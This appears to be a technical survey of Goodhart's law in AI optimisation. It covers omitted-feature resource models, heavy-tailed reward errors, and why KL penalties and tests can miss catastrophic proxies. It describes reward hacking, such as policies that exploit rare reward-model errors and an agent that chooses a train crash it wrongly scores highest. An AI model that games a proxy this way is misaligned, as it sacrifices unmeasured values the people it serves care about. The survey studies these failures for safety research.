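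−(variance of output) − (average output − 15)².

Two plans might both produce an average output of exactly 15, but if the standard deviation is 2 under one and 0.1 under the other, they score −4 and −0.01. So the AI still benefits from building spare capacity and taking control of its suppliers, because these make output steadier. The gains soon become tiny, but if nothing else is in the score, even a tiny gain justifies any sacrifice of the values left out.

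### An example with happiness and beauty

Neth's main example has only two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. True value is x + y. Neither feature can go below zero, and the budget requires that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature doubles the resources that feature requires. The best state has about 3.32 units of each feature and a value of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy includes only the other feature, x.

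Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), which is worth 6 and uses 8 + 8 = 16 units of the budget, leaving 4. The optimiser can use these to raise x to about 3.58 without changing y, which raises true value to 6.58. After that, it can increase happiness (x) only by reducing beauty (y). At first it loses one and a half units of y per unit of x gained, so true value starts to fall. By (4, 2), true value is back to 6 and the rate of loss is four to one. The process ends at about (4.25, 0), where y has run out, the rate has reached nineteen to one, and true value is 4.25.

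The proxy rises by 1.25 altogether. True value improves during the first 0.58 of that rise and falls back to its starting level over the next 0.42. An optimiser that stopped there, after four fifths of the possible rise, would have left people no worse off. The last 0.25 lowers true value by 1.75 units.

From (2, 2), worth 4, the optimiser reaches the same end point but leaves people slightly better off than they were. This state costs only 8, so the optimiser can raise x to 4, and true value to 6, before changing y. It then makes the same bad trades, which lose most of that gain and bring true value down to 4.25.

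The unspent budget is the difference between the two cases. *Constructing Goodhart* suggests that real organisations rarely have much unspent budget, because people usually make improvements that have no downside as soon as they notice them. Most organisations would then be close to the Pareto frontier, where improving one thing means giving up some of another. Pushing a proxy from there immediately harms something else, though the overall effect needn't be a loss. For example, if perfectionists run the nail factory, it may be making too few nails, and pressure to make more could help for a while.

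A comment under the post adds that the proxy looks good only when people have slack. While there is budget to spare, x and x + y rise together, so x looks like an excellent measure. Success during that period is therefore weak evidence about what will happen once the slack is gone.

### When does maximising the proxy leave people worse off?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell claim that, from any starting state, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually makes people arbitrarily worse off. They derive this from a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any chosen level of true value, the states that the budget allows (ignoring the floors) and whose true value is at least that level form a bounded set. Anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must therefore eventually run out of budget or push true value below that level.

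The Alignment Newsletter's summary of the paper lists four conditions that are together enough to produce such losses: the floors are low enough to permit serious damage; the cost and benefit of raising each feature don't depend on the levels of the others; raising any feature by one unit always costs at least some minimum amount; and the returns from raising each feature diminish towards zero.

If Compactness holds, then for any level of true value, however low, maximising an incomplete proxy will end at or below that level, provided the floor of an omitted feature is low enough. If Compactness fails, at least one incomplete proxy avoids this outcome. In an example from Neth, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The optimiser drives x to its floor as usual, but each unit of x it gives up allows another unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so maximising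 the proxy leads to the best possible state.

Neth has two objections to treating Compactness as the explanation of harm. One is that an omitted feature's floor may not be low enough for harm to occur. The example with happiness and beauty satisfies Compactness, but an optimiser starting from (2, 2) still increases true value, because beauty can't fall below zero. If beauty's floor were −10, happiness would rise by only another 0.07 and true value would end at about −5.7. Even a floor of −0.3 would turn the gain into a small loss. So people need to know how low an omitted feature can go before they can conclude anything about harm, and the theorem doesn't specify this.

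The other objection is that Compactness can't hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped curve that squeezes every value between 0 and 1. This leaves the ranking of states unchanged, and the optimiser still ends up in the same corner. But Compactness now fails, because every state has a true value above zero, including states with unlimited ugliness. It would be odd if a mere change of scale determined whether maximising happiness at the expense of beauty was a mistake.

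This objection is a reason to doubt Compactness as a general explanation, but it doesn't refute the theorem. The theorem concerns losses of unlimited size, which are impossible if value has a lower limit. Most people who worry about imperfect scores would worry about much smaller losses.

Neth proposes two conditions to replace it:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every state that is best by true value, at least one omitted feature is above its floor.
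- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its floor today, and every achievable state with that feature at its floor is worse than today.

Combined with the theorem, Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy falls short of the best achievable state, but not that it leaves people worse off than they are today. Actual Balance implies that people do end up worse off, because the process ends with the feature in question at its minimum. Actual Balance also entails Minimal Balance, because the best state is at least as good as today's and so can't be one of the states that are worse.

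| Condition | From (3, 3) | From (2, 2) | What follows for the proxy's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | holds | holds | a loss of any chosen size, if an omitted feature's floor is low enough |
| Minimal Balance | holds | holds | worse than the best achievable state |
| Actual Balance | holds | fails | worse than the starting state |

In the example, the shortfall from the best state is 2.40 wherever the process starts. Compared with the status quo, people lose 1.75 if they start from (3, 3) and gain 0.25 if they start from (2, 2). Both comparisons matter when deciding whether to use a proxy at all. Suppose that working out true value, so that one could maximise it directly, would use up 3 units of value. That would leave 3.64, less than the proxy's 4.25. Someone at (2, 2) should then maximise the proxy, while someone at (3, 3) should leave things as they are and keep 6.

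### Is Actual Balance plausible?

Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. There is often some reason for the way things are, and people who can't measure everything that matters should hesitate to sacrifice the unmeasured things completely. A department might accept slightly less significant papers in return for many more of them, but it would be worse off than today if its papers had no significance at all, however many it published.

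This condition, Actual Balance, contains most of the conclusion. If the world would be worse than today with a certain feature at its floor, the theorem is needed only to show that maximising the proxy leads there. People can then argue about whether Actual Balance is true of a particular proxy in a particular place. This is more useful than arguing about whether proxies are dangerous in general, because people can often settle it without knowing much about how to weigh one value against another.

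The answer can change as resources grow. If the budget in the example rises from 20 to 100, maximising x from (3, 3) ends at about (6.63, 0). That state is worth more than the 6 people started with, so Actual Balance no longer holds. But the best achievable state is now worth 11.29, and the shortfall from it has grown from 2.40 to 4.66.

That happens because true value is a sum, so enough happiness can make up for the loss of all beauty. If true value were x multiplied by y, the end point would be worth nothing with either budget, and Actual Balance would hold for any starting state with some of both. So the earlier disagreement over whether the components of value add or multiply matters a great deal here. A very capable optimiser would probably enlarge the budget, but that would protect people only if more of what the score counts can compensate for having none of what it omits.

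### What happens before the end

The theorem describes where optimisation ends but not how long it takes to get there. An optimiser with limited abilities might stop while true value is still rising. Neth thinks it would be foolish to count on this.

It also doesn't guarantee an early period of improvement. An optimiser starting from (3, 3) could first destroy all the beauty, halving true value to 3, before raising happiness to 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in the worst case no amount of optimisation is safe, because the optimiser might sacrifice a great deal of an omitted feature for a tiny increase in the proxy.

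They therefore add the assumption that the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it never gives up an omitted feature without getting as much as it can for the proxy. Even then, the same proxy under the same budget can be locally valid in one state and not in another. The states (2, 4) and (4, 2) are both worth 6 and both use the whole budget. At (2, 4), beauty is plentiful and each unit of it takes up a lot of the budget, so the first units of happiness require giving up only about a quarter of a unit of beauty each. True value rises to 6.64 before it starts to fall, so the proxy is locally valid there. It isn't locally valid at (4, 2), where happiness takes up more of the budget per unit and every step towards more of it lowers true value.

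Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. They define a feature's sensitivity as the extra true value people get from spending a little more of the budget on it. Their result applies when the proxy includes the features with the highest sensitivities and scores them as true value does while the omitted features stay at their present levels. An efficient optimiser that raises the proxy then also raises true value, as long as the state stays close enough to where it started.

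This supports the claim that imperfect models are safe for small improvements, but the conditions are demanding. Somebody has to know which features are most sensitive. A NeurIPS referee objected that working this out requires knowledge of true value, and anyone who had that knowledge could give it to the optimiser. The proof also doesn't establish how large the neighbourhood is. In practice, people may know roughly what is scarce without being able to write down everything they care about. A hospital manager, for example, can tell that the wards are short of nurses without a complete theory of health. Such knowledge could make a proxy locally valid, but wouldn't guarantee it.

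The model is simpler than most real decisions in other ways too. It has no competitors or other people responding to the proxy. It also leaves out uncertainty, but Neth shows that the results still hold if each feature is an average over possible outcomes, as long as people don't care how the features vary together. And it covers only proxies that leave something out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies a separate problem, where a proxy includes every feature but weighs them wrongly.

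### A dilemma for decision theory

Decision theory advises people to maximise a utility function, a numerical measure of how good they find each outcome. Neth argues that this advice is hard to follow because people have to choose which function to use. A broad function that reflects everything they care about is too complicated to write down. A narrow function that counts only a few measurable things is usable, but maximising it will eventually make things worse if Actual Balance holds.

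A decision theorist might reply that nobody needs to write down their utility function. According to the standard theorems, anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms already behaves as if they were maximising some utility function. One axiom is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. On this view, people need only keep their preferences consistent.

Neth answers that consistency is too weak a requirement. An AI system that satisfied all the axioms could still kill everyone, because the axioms don't restrict what it prefers. Telling it to learn our preferences as well doesn't help, since learning all of someone's preferences is as hard as learning their utility function. The reply is more convincing for a person making their own choices, who can judge each case themselves, than for someone who has to give instructions to a machine or a government department.

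Neth concludes that decision procedures based on maximising a measure of good consequences are often self-defeating in the long run, and applies this to cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism. This conclusion applies only to people who keep maximising one fixed measure without revising it or stopping in time. A ministry that uses a welfare index to choose between five road schemes is far from the end of the process the theorem describes. If it searched millions of possible policies for the one with the highest score, it would have much more reason to ask what the index leaves out.

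## Selecting the highest score when the score contains error

A ministry that searched millions of policies for the highest score would face regressional Goodhart even if its welfare index left nothing out, because its estimates would still contain errors. How much this matters depends on how common very large errors are and on whether bad options have larger errors than good ones.

The simplest way to study this is to treat optimisation as selection, which starts from the reference distribution and shifts probability towards options with high proxy scores.

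### Why the first small step helps

Let p(y) be the ordinary probability of option y, U(y) its proxy score and V(y) its true value. One standard way to apply optimisation pressure is to reweight the options:

q(y) = p(y) · exp(β · U(y)) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0 nothing changes, and as β grows the distribution concentrates on the option with the highest proxy score. AI companies often train a model to earn a high average reward minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the original model. The reweighted distribution is the exact solution to that problem, as Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows, and β is one divided by the strength of the penalty.

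A tiny increase in β, call it dβ, multiplies each option's probability by 1 + dβ · (U(y) − average U). Options with above-average scores gain probability and the others lose it. Average true value therefore changes at the rate

average of V · (U − average U) = Cov(V, U).

At β = 0 this is the covariance of true value and proxy among ordinary options, so if the two are positively correlated, the first small step raises true value. This is the mathematical basis for calling an imperfect model safe on the margin, and it requires no assumption about where the errors come from.

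It also guarantees nothing about later steps. The same calculation applied to the proxy gives Var(U), which is never negative, so the proxy keeps rising or stays level. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses this identity to state that true value stalls or falls once its covariance with the proxy is zero or negative under the distribution that optimisation has already changed, which is not the covariance measured at the start. For a step of any size, *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) gives the exact gain in true value as the covariance, among ordinary options, between true value and the factor by which selection multiplied each option's probability. Under strong selection, a few top scorers have very large factors, so the gain depends on how good those few are, while the original correlation depends mostly on the other options.

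### A rare output with the highest score

Gans gives an example with three possible outputs. The proxy is 60 per cent true score and 40 per cent a spurious feature that the people supplying preferences happened to reward.

| Output | Ordinary probability | True score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Output C is the worst of the three but has the highest proxy score, and it is rare. Under the ordinary distribution, the correlation between proxy and true score is 0.88, which most people would consider very good. The covariance is about 0.0097, so each unit of β at first adds about 0.01 to the expected true score. Gans calculates the starting point and the limit, and the reweighting formula gives the values in between.

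| β | Probability of C | Expected proxy score | Expected true score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 | 2.30 |
| limit | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 | 3.91 |

At first the reweighting mainly moves probability from B to A, which is an improvement. By β = 30 hardly any B is left, and the only way to raise the score further is to replace A with C. The expected true score peaks near β = 29 and falls below its starting level at about β = 121. With best-of-n, four draws would give the best result, and nineteen would give a worse result than one.

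About three quarters of the possible rise in the proxy comes before β = 30, and the true score falls by more than half over the remaining quarter. Gans chose the numbers to illustrate a point, so they don't indicate how often this happens. But they show that optimising a proxy can lead to the worst available output even when the proxy and the true score are highly correlated among ordinary outputs.

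### Errors that have nothing to do with quality

To say more, one needs an assumption about the errors. The simplest is that the proxy equals true value plus an error X that is independent of true value, so that good and bad options are equally likely to have errors of any given size. If both follow bell curves with an average of zero, the expected true value of an option with score t is

E[V | U = t] = t · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

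Suppose true value and error both have variance 1. The best-scoring of 100 options then has an average score of 3.55 and an average true value of 1.77. With 10,000 options, the averages are 5.45 and 2.72. On average, half of the winning score is error in both cases, but true value still rises. When V and U are both normal, reweighting also leaves their covariance unchanged at every β, so the effect of the first step reliably predicts the effect of every later one. Small-scale and all-out optimisation therefore differ here only through diminishing returns, since going from 100 to 10,000 options adds less than one unit of true value.

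Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, warn against treating this as the typical case. Under a bell curve, fewer than one per cent of results at least four standard deviations above average also reach five. Because extremes are so rare, a very high score most likely combines a fairly high true value with a fairly large error. If the error is heavy-tailed, its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and a very high score is more likely to come from one enormous error than from such a combination. If true value also has a sufficiently lighter tail, the very highest scores are due almost entirely to error. Thomas and Kwa prove that, in that case, as the selection threshold rises, the average true value of the options above it returns to the average without selection.

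Suppose half of all plans are good (worth 1) and half are bad (worth 0), and a planner keeps only the top-scoring fraction. The normal and exponential errors in the table have a standard deviation of 1. The power-law error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.87.

| Fraction kept | Good plans, normal error | Good plans, exponential error | Good plans, power-law error |
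|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Top half | 69% | 73% | 88% |
| Top 10% | 87% | 73% | 78% |
| Top 1% | 95% | 73% | 65% |
| Top 0.1% | 97% | 73% | 57% |
| Top 0.01% | 99% | 73% | 53% |

Of the three proxies, the power-law proxy has the highest correlation with true value, 0.50 against 0.45, and does best when the planner keeps half the plans. A planner who tested all three that way would choose it, but it is the wrong choice for keeping only one plan in a thousand.

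*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this pattern is general when true value has an upper and a lower limit. As best-of-n draws more options, normal errors lead to the highest possible true value, errors with exponential tails lead to a plateau, and heavy-tailed errors lead back to the ordinary average. The return to the average can be very slow. For Student's t errors, which are heavy-tailed, it depends on a factor n^(−1/ν), where a larger ν means a thinner tail. At 512 draws, this factor has fallen to about 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but only to 0.81 for ν = 30. In the paper's simulations, results with the ν = 30 proxy kept improving throughout, although with enough draws they would fall back to the average.

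El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turn the power-law case into a rule of thumb. They suggest selecting no smaller a fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest fraction is about the top half, and with 0.99 it is the top 14 per cent. Keeping only the top one per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is an approximation for small errors. It marks roughly where further selection begins to hurt, not where the result becomes worse than with no selection. Under this rule, the power-law proxy in the table above could not be used for any selection, even though keeping the top half helps a great deal.

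If error is independent of value, selection can't lower the average value. Better and worse options have the same spread of errors, so a better option is at least as likely to pass any threshold. A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post therefore objected to calling the result "catastrophic", since a company might conclude that strong optimisation is at worst useless. Thomas and Kwa replied that the term echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses an earlier skill entirely, and that a safety method that leaves a model no safer than before is a serious failure for anyone who relied on it.

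The effect of error also depends on the selection rule. Best-of-n uses only the proxy's ranking of the options, while exponential reweighting uses the scores themselves. It weights each option by exp(β(V + X)), which equals exp(βV) times exp(βX). If the error X is independent of the true value V, the factor exp(βX) has no effect on the distribution of V, and average true value rises with β just as it would without error. This requires the average of exp(βX) to be finite. For heavy-tailed error it is infinite, and the reweighted distribution doesn't exist.

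### Why a KL penalty doesn't prevent it

Developers hope that a penalty on KL divergence will keep a model close to behaviour that the proxy scores reliably. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail completely. If the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the original model, another model can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

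The proof constructs such a model. It copies the original nearly all the time, but raises the probability of scoring above some threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score, because an event with probability c/t contributes more than t each time. The divergence is roughly

(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / (original probability of exceeding t) ).

For a heavy-tailed score the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to nothing as t increases.

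With the power-law error from the table, raising the probability of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds about 15 to the average score and requires a divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of an error above a million from one in 10^18 to one in 10,000 adds about 150 and requires 0.003 nats. The rarer, more extreme error therefore gives ten times the increase in score for a fiftieth of the divergence. With normal error of standard deviation 1, a divergence of 0.003 nats could add less than 0.1.

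If true value has a light tail, a model this close to the original can hardly differ from it in average true value, even though its score is enormous. This result doesn't assume that error is independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues also have a positive result, which does need that assumption. They show that if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true value without limit.

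The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think a fixed penalty is more likely to let both the score and the divergence grow. They think failure is more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target. Once the average score is large, making the rare extreme outputs more extreme raises it more than making ordinary answers good.

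A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier post on the same result, argued that anyone monitoring the training would notice outputs with such absurd rewards. The post's author agreed that he had overstated how hard the behaviour was to detect, but worried about future training methods whose rewards people can't inspect. Bounding the score is a simple remedy the post suggests. If no score can exceed 1, an output that occurs one time in 10,000 can't add more than 0.0001 to the average. Another remedy is to cap how many times likelier any action may become, as quantilizers do (see the later section). Bounding the score has a drawback when the stakes really are unbounded. Kwa and colleagues mention a trading agent that would stop distinguishing between a large loss and a ruinous one.

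### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B. The small model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous.

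Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for the token sequences that Starling scores highest. The best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own output, but Llama would almost never produce it. A model that produced it one per cent of the time would diverge from Llama by about 13 nats, and its average reward would be about 0.02 higher. This is the opposite of the pathological case, in which a tiny divergence produces a huge reward.

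The evidence is reassuring about these two models but limited beyond them. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. It measured scores, not errors, although light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors. According to the post on the KL result, tails will probably be heavier where rewards come from the open world. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and agents in physics simulators have exploited bugs to reach values thousands of times higher than normal.

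If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, overoptimisation shouldn't happen, yet Gao and colleagues observed it in language models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent.

### When worse options have larger errors

The independence assumption is hard to believe for most proxies. A long review under Thomas and Kwa's post gives the example of smiling faces, which ordinarily indicate happy people but wouldn't in a world full of inanimate copies of smiling people. Similarly, an expert can usually judge a research proposal well, but not one designed to manipulate its readers. In both cases the error depends on the kind of option being scored. Thomas and Kwa agree that the assumption fails in real life, and add that ambitious plans probably have larger effects and, because they're harder to evaluate, larger errors.

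Even normally distributed errors can make most of the highest-scoring plans bad if the errors are not independent of the plans' true value. Suppose again that half of all plans are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and that errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 for good plans and 2 for bad ones. Among plans that score above 1 (the top 40 per cent), 62 per cent are good, so moderate selection helps. Above 3 the share is 25 per cent, and above 4 (roughly the top one per cent) it is under 6 per cent. Bad plans score one unit lower on average, but their errors spread twice as widely, and at very high scores the spread matters more.

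Gui and colleagues prove a general result: if errors are normally distributed and their spread depends on true value, unlimited selection leads to whichever true value has the widest spread of errors. When that value is below average, the outcome is worse than choosing at random. In one simulation where this kind of selection failed, the proxy still ranked pairs of options correctly 83 per cent of the time.

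Making a proxy more accurate can also make strong selection less effective. Kwa and colleagues consider a true value that follows a standard normal distribution and a proxy with normal errors of variance 4. If every option has such errors, the true value of selected options is about a fifth of their score, so it rises without limit as selection gets stronger. If the errors are then removed from every option whose true value is below −1 or above 1, the proxy becomes perfect for the best and worst options, but true value no longer rises without limit. This is because mediocre options with large positive errors reach very high scores far more often than excellent options do. Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but it should be 1, since the noisy options with a true value near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score.

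El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which selecting the highest score drives true value down without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value. The error's tail is heaviest for the worst options, which can't be seen from its average or variance.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a less contrived case, a recommendation algorithm whose user's tastes drift towards whatever it has already shown. The proxy estimates the user's satisfaction but greatly underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. The candidate with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best available true score was 56,539. They don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence about practice, but it illustrates how an error can depend on the option chosen, since an algorithm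 that changes its users also changes the conditions under which the proxy was accurate.

### Strong, weak and benign outcomes

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes cases by what happens to true value as the selection threshold rises towards the highest possible score.

| Outcome | Average true value in the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | reaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative among top scorers | power-law true value with a heavier tail than the error |
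| Benign | reaches its maximum, though the proxy's correlation with it among top scorers fades to zero | normal true value with smaller normal error |
| Weak | stays below its maximum | light-tailed true value with independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | falls to its minimum | heavy-tailed error that is largest when true value is low |

In their normal case, error and true value may be correlated. If a is the variance of true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, average true value above a high threshold m is approximately

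m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The numerator, a + c, is the covariance of true value and proxy, which also determines the effect of the first small step. True value therefore improves throughout optimisation if the covariance is positive, and falls from the start if it is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true value varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive covariance.

In their example of a strong outcome, true value is never negative and averages 1, and the errors follow a power law and tend to be larger when true value is smaller. The average true value of options scoring above a threshold m falls towards zero in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b here means the error has a thinner tail. Thinner tails therefore make true value fall faster, the reverse of what happens with independent errors. So advice to look for proxies with thin-tailed errors is only safe if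 the errors don't depend on true value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier called an outcome strong if proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Independent power-law error is strong by that definition but weak by the later one, because true value returns to its average without reaching its minimum. The later definition of "weak" also covers a plateau well above the starting point and a loss that stops short of the minimum, which are very different results for someone deciding whether to use a proxy at all.

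### What correlation still guarantees

Without any assumption about independence or tails, correlation does give a guarantee for steps of limited size. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves a lower bound on the gain in true value. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the original behaviour,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

Here r is the correlation between proxy and true value, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (q/p − 1)² over ordinary options. It penalises large increases in the probability of rare options much more heavily than KL divergence does. The KL construction that made a one-in-10^18 event happen one time in 10,000 has a χ² of about ten billion.

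In Gans's example, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.09 at β = 30, where the actual gain is 0.12. At β = 200, it guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.20, and the actual loss is 0.19. In this example, a correlation of 0.88 is therefore enough to guarantee an improvement under moderate selection but gives little protection against loss under strong selection.

### Finding the turning point

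In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem that true value has at most one turning point as best-of-n or exponential reweighting grows stronger. It could rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Someone who saw it fall after rising would then know that the best stopping point had passed.

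They state the theorem for any bounded true value, which is too broad. Suppose options are ranked by proxy score. The bottom 99 per cent are worth 0, those between the top 1 per cent and the top 0.01 per cent are worth 1, those between the top 0.01 per cent and the top millionth are worth 0, and the top millionth are worth 1. The average true value under best-of-n is then about 0.94 with 500 draws, 0.10 with 100,000 and almost 1 with ten million. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version, in which average true value changes direction no more often as n grows than it does as proxy rank rises. If it has a single peak across proxy ranks, it therefore has at most one under selection.

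In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, that the conditions for benign outcomes are narrow, and that developers therefore need to limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. The results on dependent errors support the claim that the conditions are narrow. But showing that a strong outcome is possible doesn't show that it is the default, and a system that selects among a few dozen answers may never come near the limit that the classification describes. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, with 32 answers per question, and found that failures among the top-scoring answers were rare and all in code generation.

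People can also estimate the turning point if they have trusted judgements of enough options, but only within the range of scores those options cover. Suppose a proxy goes badly wrong only in the top ten-thousandth of its scores. A bound that Gui and colleagues prove limits the resulting change in the average result of best-of-32 to 0.3 per cent of the range of true value, which few tests would detect. With 10,000 draws, the change can be as large as 63 per cent of that range.

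## How accurate a model must be before it can be maximised

A proxy that is wrong only about the options it scores highest can pass most tests and still mislead anyone who searches hard enough to find those options. Accuracy on every available option would rule this out. If the proxy U and true value V differ by at most ε on each one, the option with the highest proxy score is worth at most 2ε less than the best option.

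To prove this, let a be the option with the highest proxy score and b the best option by true value:

V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no option scores higher than a. If a welfare index is never off by more than 2 points out of 100, the policy with the highest index has a true welfare within 4 points of the best policy's. The full loss of 4 occurs only if the index is 2 points too high for the chosen policy and 2 points too low for the best one.

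The number of options doesn't appear in the proof, so the limit is the same for choosing between two policies as for searching a trillion. By the same reasoning, if the index predicts that a policy will improve on the status quo by 10 points, the real improvement is at least 6. If the error were small enough on every option, there would be little reason to fear wholesale optimisation more than marginal optimisation.

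### What tests can establish

Testers usually measure something weaker than maximising requires, such as how often the proxy is badly wrong on a sample. If they draw 10,000 options at random and find no bad errors, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 options in 10,000 have one. Out of a trillion options, almost 300 million could still have bad errors, and a maximiser goes wrong if just one of those has the highest score. A small average error isn't enough either, because an average of one millionth over a million options allows one option to be wrong by a full point.

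In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* (2026), Winter Cross accepts that requiring a proxy's error to be small everywhere would exclude the worst proxies, but doubts that anyone could guarantee that a proxy meets this requirement. Changing a proxy in one tiny region can drastically change its largest error, so a guarantee would have to cover every region.

### One badly scored state

Cross and colleagues study which proxies can pass the weaker kind of test. In their model, researchers train an agent until its value function resembles true value closely enough to pass, then let it optimise the world with ever greater power. A proxy is catastrophic if this optimisation eventually drives average true value down to the value of the worst possible state, however the agent optimises.

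Their first world has a finite number of states, each worth between 0 and 1. The test limits the share of states on which the proxy and true value disagree. If people consider no state perfect (worth exactly 1), a catastrophic proxy can pass if the test allows disagreement on even one state. The proxy only has to give the worst state a score of 1 and match true value everywhere else.

In one example, two trains approach a junction where an agent controls two switches. Ideally both trains go straight on. A needless turn causes delay, and if both trains turn, they crash.

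| Setting of the switches | True value | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent scores three of the four states correctly and will still choose the crash. Testers could easily check all four states, but each extra switch doubles the number of states, and 20 switches give over a million.

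A wrong score does more harm the harder the agent searches. Suppose an agent draws random settings of 20 on/off switches and keeps the one it scores highest, and that one setting that causes a crash wrongly has the highest score. With 100 draws, the agent will choose the crash in about one in 10,000 searches. With a million draws, it will do so about 61 per cent of the time. The proxy is the same in both cases, and almost any test that samples settings would miss the error.

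The test can be looser if people regard some states as perfect. As long as true value takes at least three different levels, a catastrophic proxy must then be wrong about every perfect state as well as one of the worst. If a tenth of all states are perfect, a test that allows disagreement about 5 per cent of states would exclude every catastrophic proxy. But this depends on a strict definition, under which a proxy is catastrophic only if every possible optimiser of it ends up in one of the worst states. If going straight were worth 1.0 and the agent also gave the crash 1.0, the proxy wouldn't count as catastrophic because the two would tie, but an agent that used it might still choose the crash.

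### A thin spike of error

In the second world, states vary continuously, like the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Value functions are continuous and run from 0 to 1. To pass the test, a proxy may be off by more than some tolerance on only a small share of sampled states. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass no matter how small the tolerance and the share are.

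They construct such a proxy by altering true value slightly. With a tolerance of 0.1, they first lower every score above 0.95 to 0.95, a change too small for the test to count. They then find the worst state and add a narrow spike that raises its score to 1. No state outside the spike scores above 0.95, so a maximiser ends up at the worst state. A second spike, pointing down to 0, keeps the proxy on the required scale. However strict the test is, they can make the spikes narrow enough for the proxy to pass. Always including the worst state in the test hardly helps, because the spike can go right beside it, where true value is almost as low.

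The proof allows the spike to be as steep as necessary. Suppose instead that neither function could change by more than 5 across the width of the world. A proxy that was wrong by 1 at some state would then be wrong to some degree for at least a tenth of the world's width on one side of that state. In a one-dimensional world, testers would soon notice the error. But in ten dimensions, the affected region could be as small as a tenth of the width in each direction, or one ten-billionth of the whole, and random sampling would need billions of draws to find it. So even if learned models are fairly smooth, smoothness alone doesn't make testing practical in a complicated world.

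### The right values with the wrong weights

In their third setting, unlike in the resource model with omitted features, Cross and colleagues assume that the agent's score includes everything people care about and rises whenever any of it increases. The score is wrong only about how much of one thing is worth giving up for another. They prove that if the achievable amounts of each thing are limited, every point on the Pareto frontier, including the one people like least, maximises some score of this kind.

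They imagine an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. A score can rise with both and still lead the agent to buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible, leaving customers with no satisfaction.

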